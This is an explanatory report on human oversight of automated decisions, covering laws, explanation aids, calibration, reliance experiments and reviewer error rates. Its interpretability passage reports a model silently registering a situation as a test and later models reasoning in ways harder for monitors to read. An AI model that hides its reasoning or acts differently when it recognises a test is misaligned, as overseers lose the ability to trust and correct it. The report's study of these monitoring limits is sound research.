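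The right is weaker than the definition. The deployer has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only after the adverse decision. DLA Piper notes that Colorado, unlike California, provides no opt-out. Applicants can have inaccurate personal data corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores". The roofer can have his income corrected if the office recorded it wrongly, but he cannot demand a new score if the system assessed the correct figure wrongly.

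The reviewer also gets to understand more of the output than the roofer does. The reviewer must have access to the principal factors, while the roofer gets a description of the decision and the system's role in it, and instructions for finding out the system's name, version and types of data. He might be told that "a scoring system assessed your application" without learning that irregular income was the problem. The legislature told the attorney general to clarify by rule what these notices must contain, which could improve this.

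Some of the Act's exclusions are broad. Fraud prevention activities don't count as consequential decisions, so a system like MIDAS, which falsely accused unemployed people in Michigan, might fall outside the Act. Most healthcare providers and many insurers have separate arrangements.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and affected people have no new right to sue. A deployer usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature assumed the work would need two-fifths of a full-time post and set aside $46,190 for the Department of Law in the first year, which won't pay for many investigations.

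The Act is stronger on liability between companies. In discrimination cases, courts divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did, and a contract that makes one cover the other's liability is generally void. This addresses a complaint that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made about the UK, where developers can push liability onto the offices that buy their systems.

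Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, China's main rule on automated decisions about individuals, also belongs in this group. In force since November 2021, it lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and refuse to accept a decision made solely by automated means. The law covers state bodies as well as companies. A company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover for serious violations, whereas a state body faces an order to correct the problem, and the officials responsible may be disciplined.

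The word "solely" creates the same difficulty as in the EU, and Article 24 doesn't define how much a caseworker must do before the roofer loses his right to refuse. China's 2021 ethical norms for AI are broader and include a right to stop an AI system at any time, but they are not binding law. Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI mostly place duties on service providers, so they are closer to the Korean design.

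### Instructions to government departments

A government can also set rules for its own staff. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to US federal agencies. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or otherwise significant effects on people's rights or safety.

If the caseworker weighs the score against three other documents, an agency could argue that the score was not the "principal basis" for the decision. In Canada the directive would still apply, because it covers any score that contributes to the decision.

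Once the memorandum applies, the agency must test the system, assess its impact and monitor it. The people operating the system need enough training to interpret and act on its output. The agency must provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The memorandum therefore covers the caseworker's role before a decision and the reviewer's role after it, but the agency decides how much each does.

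Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and an agency that cannot comply must stop using the system. On paper, that is a more severe consequence than a Korean fine. But an agency's chief AI officer, who works for the agency that wants to keep the system running, can waive a requirement in writing, for example if it would unacceptably impede critical operations. An applicant cannot enforce the memorandum in court, and it doesn't directly bind the local authorities that run much of America's housing assistance.

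The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) is guidance for civil servants. In Crick's summary, it calls for people to be in control at the important stages and for a person to validate high-risk decisions. Staff should also be able to step in, and there should be a way to have a decision reviewed. (Crick advises the department that now includes the Playbook's publisher, and discloses this.) Validation before a refusal would help the roofer more than a review he has to request. But the Playbook creates no penalty for an office that skips this validation, and his enforceable rights still come from UK data protection law.

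Instructions like these have a practical advantage over legislation because a government can revise them in months and already controls the budgets and managers that determine whether a caseworker has time to read a file. But the government is also supervising itself, and the people who would have to publish an embarrassing finding about a benefits system would not welcome it.

### Guidance without sanctions

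The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations that use it should define, assess and document how people will oversee a system, and decide who is responsible for what. They should also have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. For the benefits office, that could mean overriding the roofer's score, taking self-employed applicants out of the system, or shutting it down. The office would set the error rate for taking any of these steps, because the framework doesn't specify one.

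Singapore's 2020 Model AI Governance Framework gives more help with that kind of choice. An organisation weighs the likelihood and severity of harm, then decides whether a person should approve each output, supervise the system or stay out of the process. Film recommendations can go unreviewed because a wrong one does little harm, but a wrong refusal of housing support can leave someone without a home. The approach resembles Canada's levels, but the result doesn't bind the organisation. Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify, also includes human agency and oversight among its 11 principles, and the country has since published a separate framework for AI agents.

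Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued guidelines for businesses, *AI 事業者ガイドライン*, in 2024. The guidelines put human judgement under the heading of fairness: businesses should consider involving a person at a suitable point so that the AI doesn't make unfair decisions alone. This gives the reviewer a clear purpose, which many of the binding laws don't. That purpose may be too narrow, since the roofer's problem could be an ordinary error about income, unrelated to discrimination. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets a national policy but has no fines for businesses that disregard the guidelines.

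Australia's AI Ethics Principles say that people should be able to challenge an AI system that significantly affects them, and that human oversight should be possible. October 2025 guidance from the National AI Centre lists maintaining human control as one of six essential practices. Both are voluntary, even though Robodebt had already shown the harm done when officials process automated debt notices without checking them. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law is due to require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs make significant decisions or substantially contribute to them. The disclosure could tell people affected that a system was involved, but it would not give them a right to human review.

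India's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, include human oversight under a "People First" principle and call for systems that are "Understandable by Design", with explanations that users and regulators can follow. The guidelines rely on existing laws for now instead of proposing a general AI act, so an Indian applicant would have to base a complaint on the law governing the benefit or on ordinary administrative law.

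Guidance can be more open about the limits of human oversight than legislation usually is. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* warns that human oversight alone does not guarantee safe or ethical use. It recommends setting requirements for each system separately, even when two systems are technically similar, and writing them into procurement documents. Including them in procurement documents is one of the few ways to give voluntary guidance some force, because an office whose contract requires an override can refuse to pay for a system without one.

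Legislators can also write guidance into law and later remove it. Colorado's 2024 act gave companies a possible defence that depended partly on following NIST's framework or a similar one. The 2026 replacement contains no such defence.

### The frameworks compared

| Rule and status | What triggers it | What people must understand | What a person can change | Before or after the effect | What follows a breach |
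|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive, in force for federal departments | A system makes or supports an administrative decision | Staff: how to use and explain the system. Applicant: main reasons for a refusal | The decision | Before, at Levels III and IV | Internal government measures; no fine |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Use in a listed area with significant effects | Staff: the system's limits and when to escalate. Users: main criteria behind results | The system's operation, including rollback | Either, as the operator decides | Fine of up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
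| Brazil's bill, as the Senate approved it in 2024 | High-risk system | Affected person: an explanation of the decision | The decision, on review | Both | Fine of up to 50 million reais or 2 per cent of turnover |
| California's rules, compliance due by January 2027 | A business replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Reviewer: how to interpret and use the output | The decision | Before with an opt-out, after with an appeal | Civil penalties |
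| Colorado's act, due to apply from January 2027 | Output materially influences a consequential decision | Reviewer: limits, inputs and principal factors | The decision | After | Action by the attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021 | Automated decision with a major effect on a person | Affected person: an explanation | The person can refuse a solely automated decision | No set point | Fines for companies; correction and discipline in state bodies |
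| US memorandum M-25-21, issued in 2025 | Output is a principal basis for a significant federal decision | Operators: how to interpret and act on the output | The decision, on review or appeal | Both | The agency must stop using the system, unless it has a waiver |
| UK AI Playbook, guidance since 2025 | High-risk decisions in government | Staff: enough to validate the decision | The decision | Before, with later review | No penalty of its own |
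| NIST framework and guidance in Japan, Australia, India and Singapore | The organisation chooses to follow it | Varies | Varies, up to shutting the system down | The organisation decides | None |

### One refusal in Canada, South Korea and Colorado

Suppose the roofer's refusal letter is dated 1 March 2027. The system scored him 22, and the caseworker signed the letter without opening his income figures.

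Suppose a Canadian federal department runs the scheme and its system is at Level III. If the final directive follows the 2024 draft, the department has breached the directive before it sends the letter, because nobody reviewed the recommendation for accuracy. The letter has to explain the principal factors in the decision, so the roofer learns that his irregular income counted against him and can raise this in an appeal. If the risk score had been a few points lower, the system would have been at Level II and could have refused him without a caseworker, but he would still be entitled to the reasons.

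In South Korea, the first step is to establish who the operator is. If it is the software company, the company must have given the office a way to intervene and have a responsible manager whom people can contact. The company may have complied fully even though the caseworker didn't use that mechanism. Its explanation might reveal that the system handles irregular income badly. The office could then stop the scoring and reverse the affected refusals, including the roofer's. Until then, he depends on an ordinary administrative appeal.

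If Colorado's Act has taken effect and a private contractor runs the scheme, the Act clearly applies. The roofer should have seen a notice about the system when he applied. By 31 March the contractor must tell him what role the system played and how to request a review. The review happens only if he requests it. A trained reviewer must then read his accounts without defaulting to the system's output of 22, and can grant the benefit. The Act sets no deadline for this review, so he could get the benefit after he has lost his tenancy.

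## What an overseer must understand and whether explanations help

Colorado's law calls for a reviewer to know what a system's output is for, where the system is weak and which factors mattered most. Most other rules set a lower or vaguer standard. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, criticize the Act for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, although researchers distinguish them. None of these terms specifies what an overseer must know before overriding an output.

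### Limits, meaning and reasons

An overseer might understand what the system can and cannot do, for instance that it is usually right about people with a steady wage but much less often about the self-employed. She might understand what an output of 22 means, that is, whether it is a chance of qualifying, a rank or a number of points. Or she might understand why the system gave a roofer 22 and a plumber with the same yearly income 61.

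To override the refusal, she needs a good reason to think it is wrong, but that reason doesn't have to come from the system. If she adds up the roofer's twelve monthly incomes, compares the total with the limit and finds that he qualifies, she can grant the benefit without knowing how the system arrived at 22. She does need to know what the 22 means, because she can't sensibly disagree with a number she misreads. She also needs to know the system's limits so that she can choose which files to check, since she doesn't have time to recalculate them all. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with an AI, cites earlier experiments in which such teams improved once the people had an accurate picture of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI did not improve.

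Knowing why the system produced an output matters more for tasks other than overriding it. The office needs the reasons to explain the refusal to the roofer, and the provider needs them to repair the system. The caseworker needs them for an override mainly when she can't check the answer herself. For example, nothing in the file can confirm or refute a prediction that a tenant will fall behind with the rent next year, so she would want to know whether the prediction depends on something false or irrelevant.

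The EDPS wants operators to have confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision so that they can judge whether the logic is sound, but people don't reliably use explanations this way.

### The main aids and how they mislead

**Feature attribution** gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. For a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, the provider can read these numbers directly. For a more complicated model it has to estimate them, and LIME is a popular tool for this. LIME makes many altered copies of the roofer's application (one with steadier income, one with a smaller household), runs them through the system and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. The caseworker might then see "income variation −30, household size +6, rent +4".

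The weighted sum approximates the system only for applications similar to this one, and it can be wrong about the system. Even an exact attribution doesn't show whether income variation should count at all. Teodorescu and colleagues also warn of "fairwashing", where explanation tools wrongly indicate that a model is unbiased. If the system marks down self-employed people using the payment dates on their bank statements, the chart may list "payment dates", which looks harmless.

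**A counterfactual** describes a change that would have altered the output. A bank might tell a loan applicant that it would have said yes if their income were £2,000 higher. Software finds counterfactuals by varying the application until the output changes, usually looking for the smallest change that works. Most refusals have several. Borrowing £5,000 less or having lived another year at the same address might also have led to approval, so whoever chooses which counterfactual to display largely decides what will look like the cause. A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee future approval, because the bank may have updated its model by the time the applicant returns with the extra £2,000.

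People also find it hard to predict how a model's output will change when its input does. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output for a given input, and then for a changed input. Accuracy fell as the number of calculation steps rose, even though researchers typically regard these models as interpretable.

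**Similar past cases** suit caseworkers well because they already reason from precedent. The system retrieves the applications most similar to the roofer's and shows their outcomes. But the system also determines which applications count as similar. If it gives too much weight to irregular income, it will retrieve other people with irregular incomes whom the office wrongly refused, and those refusals will appear to support another wrong one.

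**Stated confidence** is a numerical estimate of how likely the output is to be right. It is the easiest aid to read, but it misleads whenever it is too high or too low.

**A language model's own account** of its answer is usually either a reasoning trace, which it writes before the answer, or an explanation, which it writes afterwards. The model generates both in the same way as any other text, so they may not match the computation that led to the answer, even if they read like a colleague's explanation. Sometimes they don't match the answer either. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites work that measured how far models' explanations support or contradict their own outputs, and found that a large portion lacked this consistency.

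### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the outputs it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the outputs into groups by stated confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, counting larger groups for more:

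$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here *B* is the number of groups, *n_b* the number of outputs in group *b*, *N* the total number of outputs, *acc_b* the share of the group that is correct, and *conf_b* the group's average stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated system has an ECE of zero.

Suppose the provider tests the benefits system on 1,000 old applications with known answers.

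| Stated confidence | Outputs | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% | 10 points |
| 75% | 400 | 220 | 55% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14, so the system is overconfident by 14 percentage points on average. A caseworker who trusts the 95 per cent figure expects 30 mistakes in the upper group, but there are 90.

This kind of overconfidence is common in neural networks and can often be fixed. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used isotonic regression to correct a text classifier's poorly calibrated scores. This method replaces each stated confidence with the success rate observed at about that level in cases with known answers. In the example, 95 would become 85 and 75 would become 55.

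A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. A system that attaches 73 per cent confidence to every output, and is right 73 per cent of the time, has an ECE of zero but does not help the caseworker find the mistakes.

Averages can also hide the groups whose outputs most need checking. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs at 90 per cent confidence, 900 about employees and 100 about self-employed people. If it is right about 846 of the employees and 54 of the self-employed, it is right 900 times out of 1,000 and its calibration looks perfect. Yet its accuracy is 94 per cent for employees and only 54 per cent for the self-employed. An office that buys such a system should therefore ask for the calibration of each sizeable group as well as the overall figure.

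### The experiments up to 2021

Much of the early case for explanations came from experiments in which people did better with an AI that gave explanations than they did alone. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI alone did far better than the people alone, and better than the two together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, people with AI help 74.6 per cent and the AI alone 87.0 per cent. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often, even a bad explanation, will raise their score.

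Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They selected the examples so that the AI was right 84 per cent of the time on the reviews and 65 per cent on the logic questions, about as often as an unaided person. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

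On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence they scored 89 per cent, better than people or the AI alone. Adding highlights to explain the AI's answer gave 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. The book reviews did not show this pattern, perhaps because people found most of the AI's mistakes there easy to spot.

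The AI's confidence scores were useful for finding its mistakes. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them in the half where its confidence was lower. A person with time to check only 25 reviews could have covered those seven by checking that half. Bansal and colleagues tried to use this pattern by showing people arguments for both answers whenever confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less on those cases, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

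*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested something closer to full transparency. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same details and predicted price for each apartment. The experiments varied whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether people could see how much each input added to the price or only the result.

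People who could see the workings of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, so in one sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments, where following the model would have helped them, they followed it no more closely than people who couldn't see the workings. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the workings stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't, even though the $350,000 was on their screens.

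Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, and two further experiments support this. People who made their own estimates before they saw the model's were better at correcting its mistakes. And when a note pointed out the odd layout of a three-bathroom apartment, the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared. The roofer's benefits application is unusual too. On this evidence, a line reading "monthly income varies far more than in most applications" would help his case more than a table of weights.

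Both studies used online workers on everyday tasks, so they don't show whether professionals would do better in their own field. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician read 17 patient descriptions and chose a drug for each. Twelve of the 17 came with a recommendation, and a third of those recommendations were deliberately bad. A panel of five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1), so the scores below are average ratings, not percentages of right answers.

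Without a recommendation the clinicians averaged 0.357. With one they averaged 0.356.

| What came with the recommendation | Score when it was good | Score when it was bad |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A placebo: one line about diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Specialists' rules of thumb for prescribing | 0.390 | 0.327 |

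The most important result is the 0.262. Clinicians did significantly worse with a bad recommendation and a short, readable list of patient features than with no recommendation. The margin of error around 0.262 overlaps heavily with the one around 0.298, where there was no explanation, so the experiment is much better evidence that such explanations fail to protect people than that they do harm. The clinicians' confidence in their own choices barely changed, from 3.67 out of 5 without a recommendation to 3.62 with a bad one, so they had little sense of when a recommendation had misled them.

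Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to be slightly less accurate and more confident. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose in line with the recommendation 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those who said they weren't familiar at all.

Jacobs and colleagues labelled every recommendation as coming from a different model, so nobody could learn how reliable a particular system was. That made the task harder in one respect than ordinary work, where a caseworker who has used the same software for five years has had the chance to learn this.

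The clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. They would have scored 0.667 if they had taken the top recommendation each time. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2025 review that found under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, though this depended heavily on the context. When people reject too much advice, an explanation that makes them accept more advice, both good and bad, can raise their overall accuracy. This supports using explanations, but it is awkward for oversight because the improvement comes from people intervening less.

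### Explanations written by language models

The older experiments used highlighted words, weights and short arguments as explanations. A language model can now write a page of fluent reasoning about the roofer's case, but early evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), researchers gave separate groups of people a model's answers with its reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, or an explanation written afterwards. The participants could not verify the answers, as is often the case when people ask a model about an unfamiliar subject. Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. The researchers call them "persuasive but not informative". Bansal and colleagues had found much the same with cruder explanations.

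*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports contrary evidence from three experiments, which used visual pattern puzzles and the same kind of law school logic questions as Bansal and colleagues. On the logic questions, explanations from a language model led to higher accuracy and better recovery from the AI's errors than either expert-written explanations or displays of probability. They did not show the same advantage on the visual puzzles.

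The most likely reason these results differ is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the explanation. If the model's argument skips a step or contradicts the question, a careful reader can spot it. People who cannot check the solution can judge only how well it is written, and language models write well whether or not they are right. The two studies also differ in other ways, so this is an interpretation that neither study established.

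A benefits office that uses a language model to summarise applications could require every factual statement to cite a page in the file, and give the rest of the summary no weight. A caseworker can check "Income fell below the minimum in March, May and August" against a bank statement in a minute, but "The overall pattern suggests financial instability" gives her nothing specific to check.

### Reading a model's internal activity

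A model's written account may not match its computation, so an alternative is to examine the computation itself. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers come close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information. Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy.

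The method has already helped researchers find out why an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The descriptions also contained signs that the model was registering a situation as a test without writing this down.

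But the descriptions contain made-up details. When a passage is about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might refer to a king the passage never mentions. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truth, so the researchers look for recurring themes and distrust single details. An investigator with a week to spare can work this way, but it would be dangerous in a benefits office, where the made-up detail might be a missed rent payment.

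In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues set a harder test, judging an explanation by whether it helps predict what a model will do when the input changes. For example, if misleading names in code caused a model's programming error, changing those names should prevent it. Their software found thousands of unexpected behaviours, ran 5 to 15 such edits on each, and recorded how often the behaviour still occurred. They then asked AI agents to predict the results. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including the one from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

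None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually included both the feature of the input and the behaviour, but almost never indicated whether the feature had caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these behaviours were simple, and that auditors use the tools on more sophisticated ones. They still advise treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive.

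Ordinary overseers can use the same method, just as a provider can alter CVs to test a hiring model. If the benefits office resubmits the roofer's application with his income spread evenly and the score rises, the office knows that his irregular income counted against him.

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved from seeking a full understanding of how neural networks work to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This research includes detecting when a model departs from its developers' intentions without saying so, and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious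 reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Part of Anthropic's motive is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly says that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. An office that plans to oversee a language model by reading its reasoning should not assume this will work as well with next year's version.

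Tools for reading activations are still improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a better way to read the concepts a model represents partway through its processing, though they ask readers to treat it as an early result. Little of this will reach the caseworker soon. The methods were made for language models, and they need access to a model's internals, which even the provider may lack if it builds on another company's model. If the benefits system is a weighted sum of a dozen inputs, the provider can publish the weights instead.

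### Explaining an output or checking it

Supporters of explanation have a good argument that the experiments don't fully answer. A caseworker who sees no reasons can't tell whether the system has picked up something she has missed. Suppose it scored another applicant 22 because his bank account also appears on three other people's applications. If she checks only his income, she will find that he qualifies, override the refusal and quite possibly pay a fraudster, which an explanation would have prevented. Explanations may also save time. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, notes that they seem to let people use AI support more efficiently in some cases.

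But the fact about the bank account, which she can look up, would have stopped her. She would gain little from learning that "account history" contributed −33. In the experiments, too, people did better when they had something to check or a sign of where to look, such as a note about an odd layout or a logical argument they could follow step by step. They did no better with only a plausible explanation of why the system was right.

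Tested reliability can't replace this checking, because it describes groups. If the system is right about 54 per cent of self-employed applicants, the caseworker knows that she should open the roofer's file, but she can't tell from that figure whether the system is right about the roofer. The provider's accuracy figures also depend on whom it tested, and results for last year's applicants may not hold for this year's.

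Where the overseer can check the answer, an explanation is useful but not necessary for an override, and it is never enough by itself. An office that can afford only one improvement would probably do best to put the roofer's twelve income figures next to his score, along with the system's error rate for people like him and a warning that the figures are unusual. It can add a chart of feature attributions later.

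Loan decisions are harder to check because a loan officer can confirm an applicant's salary but not a prediction that the applicant will fail to repay. If the bank refuses the loan, it will never find out whether the prediction was right. The officer has to rely on the system's past accuracy and whatever explanation she can get. Her strongest reason for an override is a specific fact that was missing or wrong in the system's data, such as a new job that starts next month. A general feeling that the applicant seems reliable is a much weaker reason, because the bank can measure the system's accuracy, while few banks have measured their loan officers' accuracy.

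## Whether people catch wrong outputs

An overseer with good information can still accept a wrong output, or replace a right one with a wrong decision of her own. Any estimate of the effect of her review has to include both kinds of mistake.

### When review lowers the error rate

Consider a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the roofer qualifies for housing support. The system gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. The caseworker catches a share *c* of the wrong outputs and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the right ones. The share of wrong final decisions is then:

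$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

The first term counts the mistakes she misses, and the second counts the mistakes she adds. Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong (*e* = 5%) and she catches 30 of them (*c* = 60%). If she also overrides 19 of the 950 right outputs (*f* = 2%), 39 final decisions are wrong, or 3.9%. If she overrides 38 of them (*f* = 4%), the total rises to 58, or 5.8%. Fewer decisions would then be wrong without her, even though she catches most of the system's mistakes.

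Her review lowers the error rate only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*.

| System's error rate (*e*) | *c*/*f* must exceed | If *c* = 60%, *f* must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |

The required ratio grows as the system improves, because she has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly override. If an office buys a more accurate system and keeps the same review, a review that was useful may therefore become harmful. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when errors are rare, so her catch rate may also fall.

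The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, which few offices would accept. Suppose the caseworker reviews only refusals, 5 per cent of which are wrong, and the office considers it five times as bad to refuse someone who qualifies as to pay someone who doesn't. The required ratio falls from 19 to 3.8. A caseworker with *c* = 60% and *f* = 4% has a ratio of 15, so her review is now worth having.

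The formula also assumes that overriding a wrong output produces a right decision. That is true for yes-or-no answers, but a caseworker who rejects a wrong benefit amount may replace it with another wrong amount.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory explains *c* and *f* by two properties of the person. Suppose each file makes the caseworker suspicious of the output to some degree. Wrong outputs usually make her more suspicious than right ones, but some right outputs make her more suspicious than some wrong ones. Her **sensitivity** is the difference between her average suspicion of wrong outputs and of right ones, measured in standard deviations. Her **threshold** is how suspicious she has to be before she overrides the output.

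*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people who check AI-assisted work:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(c) - \Phi^{-1}(f) \qquad k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(c) + \Phi^{-1}(f)\right]$$

Here *d′* is sensitivity and *k* is the threshold. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 2 per cent becomes about −2.05. If *d′* is zero, she overrides right outputs as often as wrong ones. A higher *k* means she is more reluctant to override anything.

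Suppose three caseworkers each review 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, of 50 | 30 | 10 | 37 |
| Right outputs overridden, of 950 | 19 | 39 | 47 |
| Total overrides | 49 | 49 | 84 |
| Wrong final decisions | 39 | 79 | 60 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Threshold (*k*) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Anna and Ben override equally often, but Ben's applicants get twice as many wrong decisions. Clara is as good as Anna at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but she overrides more readily, so she catches more mistakes and still leaves applicants worse off than the system alone would.

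An override rate therefore measures neither sensitivity nor threshold, because it depends on both and on the system's error rate. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That figure could come from officers who behave like Anna or from officers who behave like Ben.

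The best threshold depends on how common wrong outputs are. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, an overseer should act when what she sees is sufficiently more likely to come from a wrong output than from a right one. If missing a wrong output is as bad as overriding a right one, it must be at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely, which is again 19. With that threshold, Anna would catch only about 23 of the 50 wrong outputs but override just 7 right ones, and wrong decisions would fall from 39 to about 35.

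By the same calculation, if the system errs once in 100 outputs, she would catch 2 mistakes in 10 and reduce wrong decisions from 10 to about 9. She could do more only by getting better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, for example if the office gave her better information about each file.

An AI system can also change how much evidence a person needs before flagging a problem, without anyone noticing. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists with AI support found 7 per cent fewer of the cancers, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose by 28 per cent. Both changes are consistent with the radiologists needing more evidence before they flagged a scan. They also took 13 seconds per examination instead of 21.

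*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement rates can hide a shift in people's decision threshold. It reports that people kept roughly the same threshold as when they worked unaided if a system helped them weigh possible answers without recommending one.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the mammography experiment that the EDPS cites. In it, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

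| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With these rates and 30 per cent of suggestions wrong, the formula gives an error rate of about 38 per cent for the inexperienced radiologists, 36 per cent for the moderately experienced and 29 per cent for the very experienced. Only the very experienced radiologists were wrong less often than the suggestions, by about one percentage point.

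The drop from 82 to 46 per cent doesn't all come from automation bias, because radiologists also make mistakes alone and the comparison includes no readings made without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures don't apply directly to clinics. Radiologists would probably soon stop trusting a working product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

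In a pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists were right 61 per cent of the time without consulting the AI and 65 per cent of the time with it. But the AI's suggestions were right 73 per cent of the time, so the radiologists would have done better to accept every one. Their decisions were right 78 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 28 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

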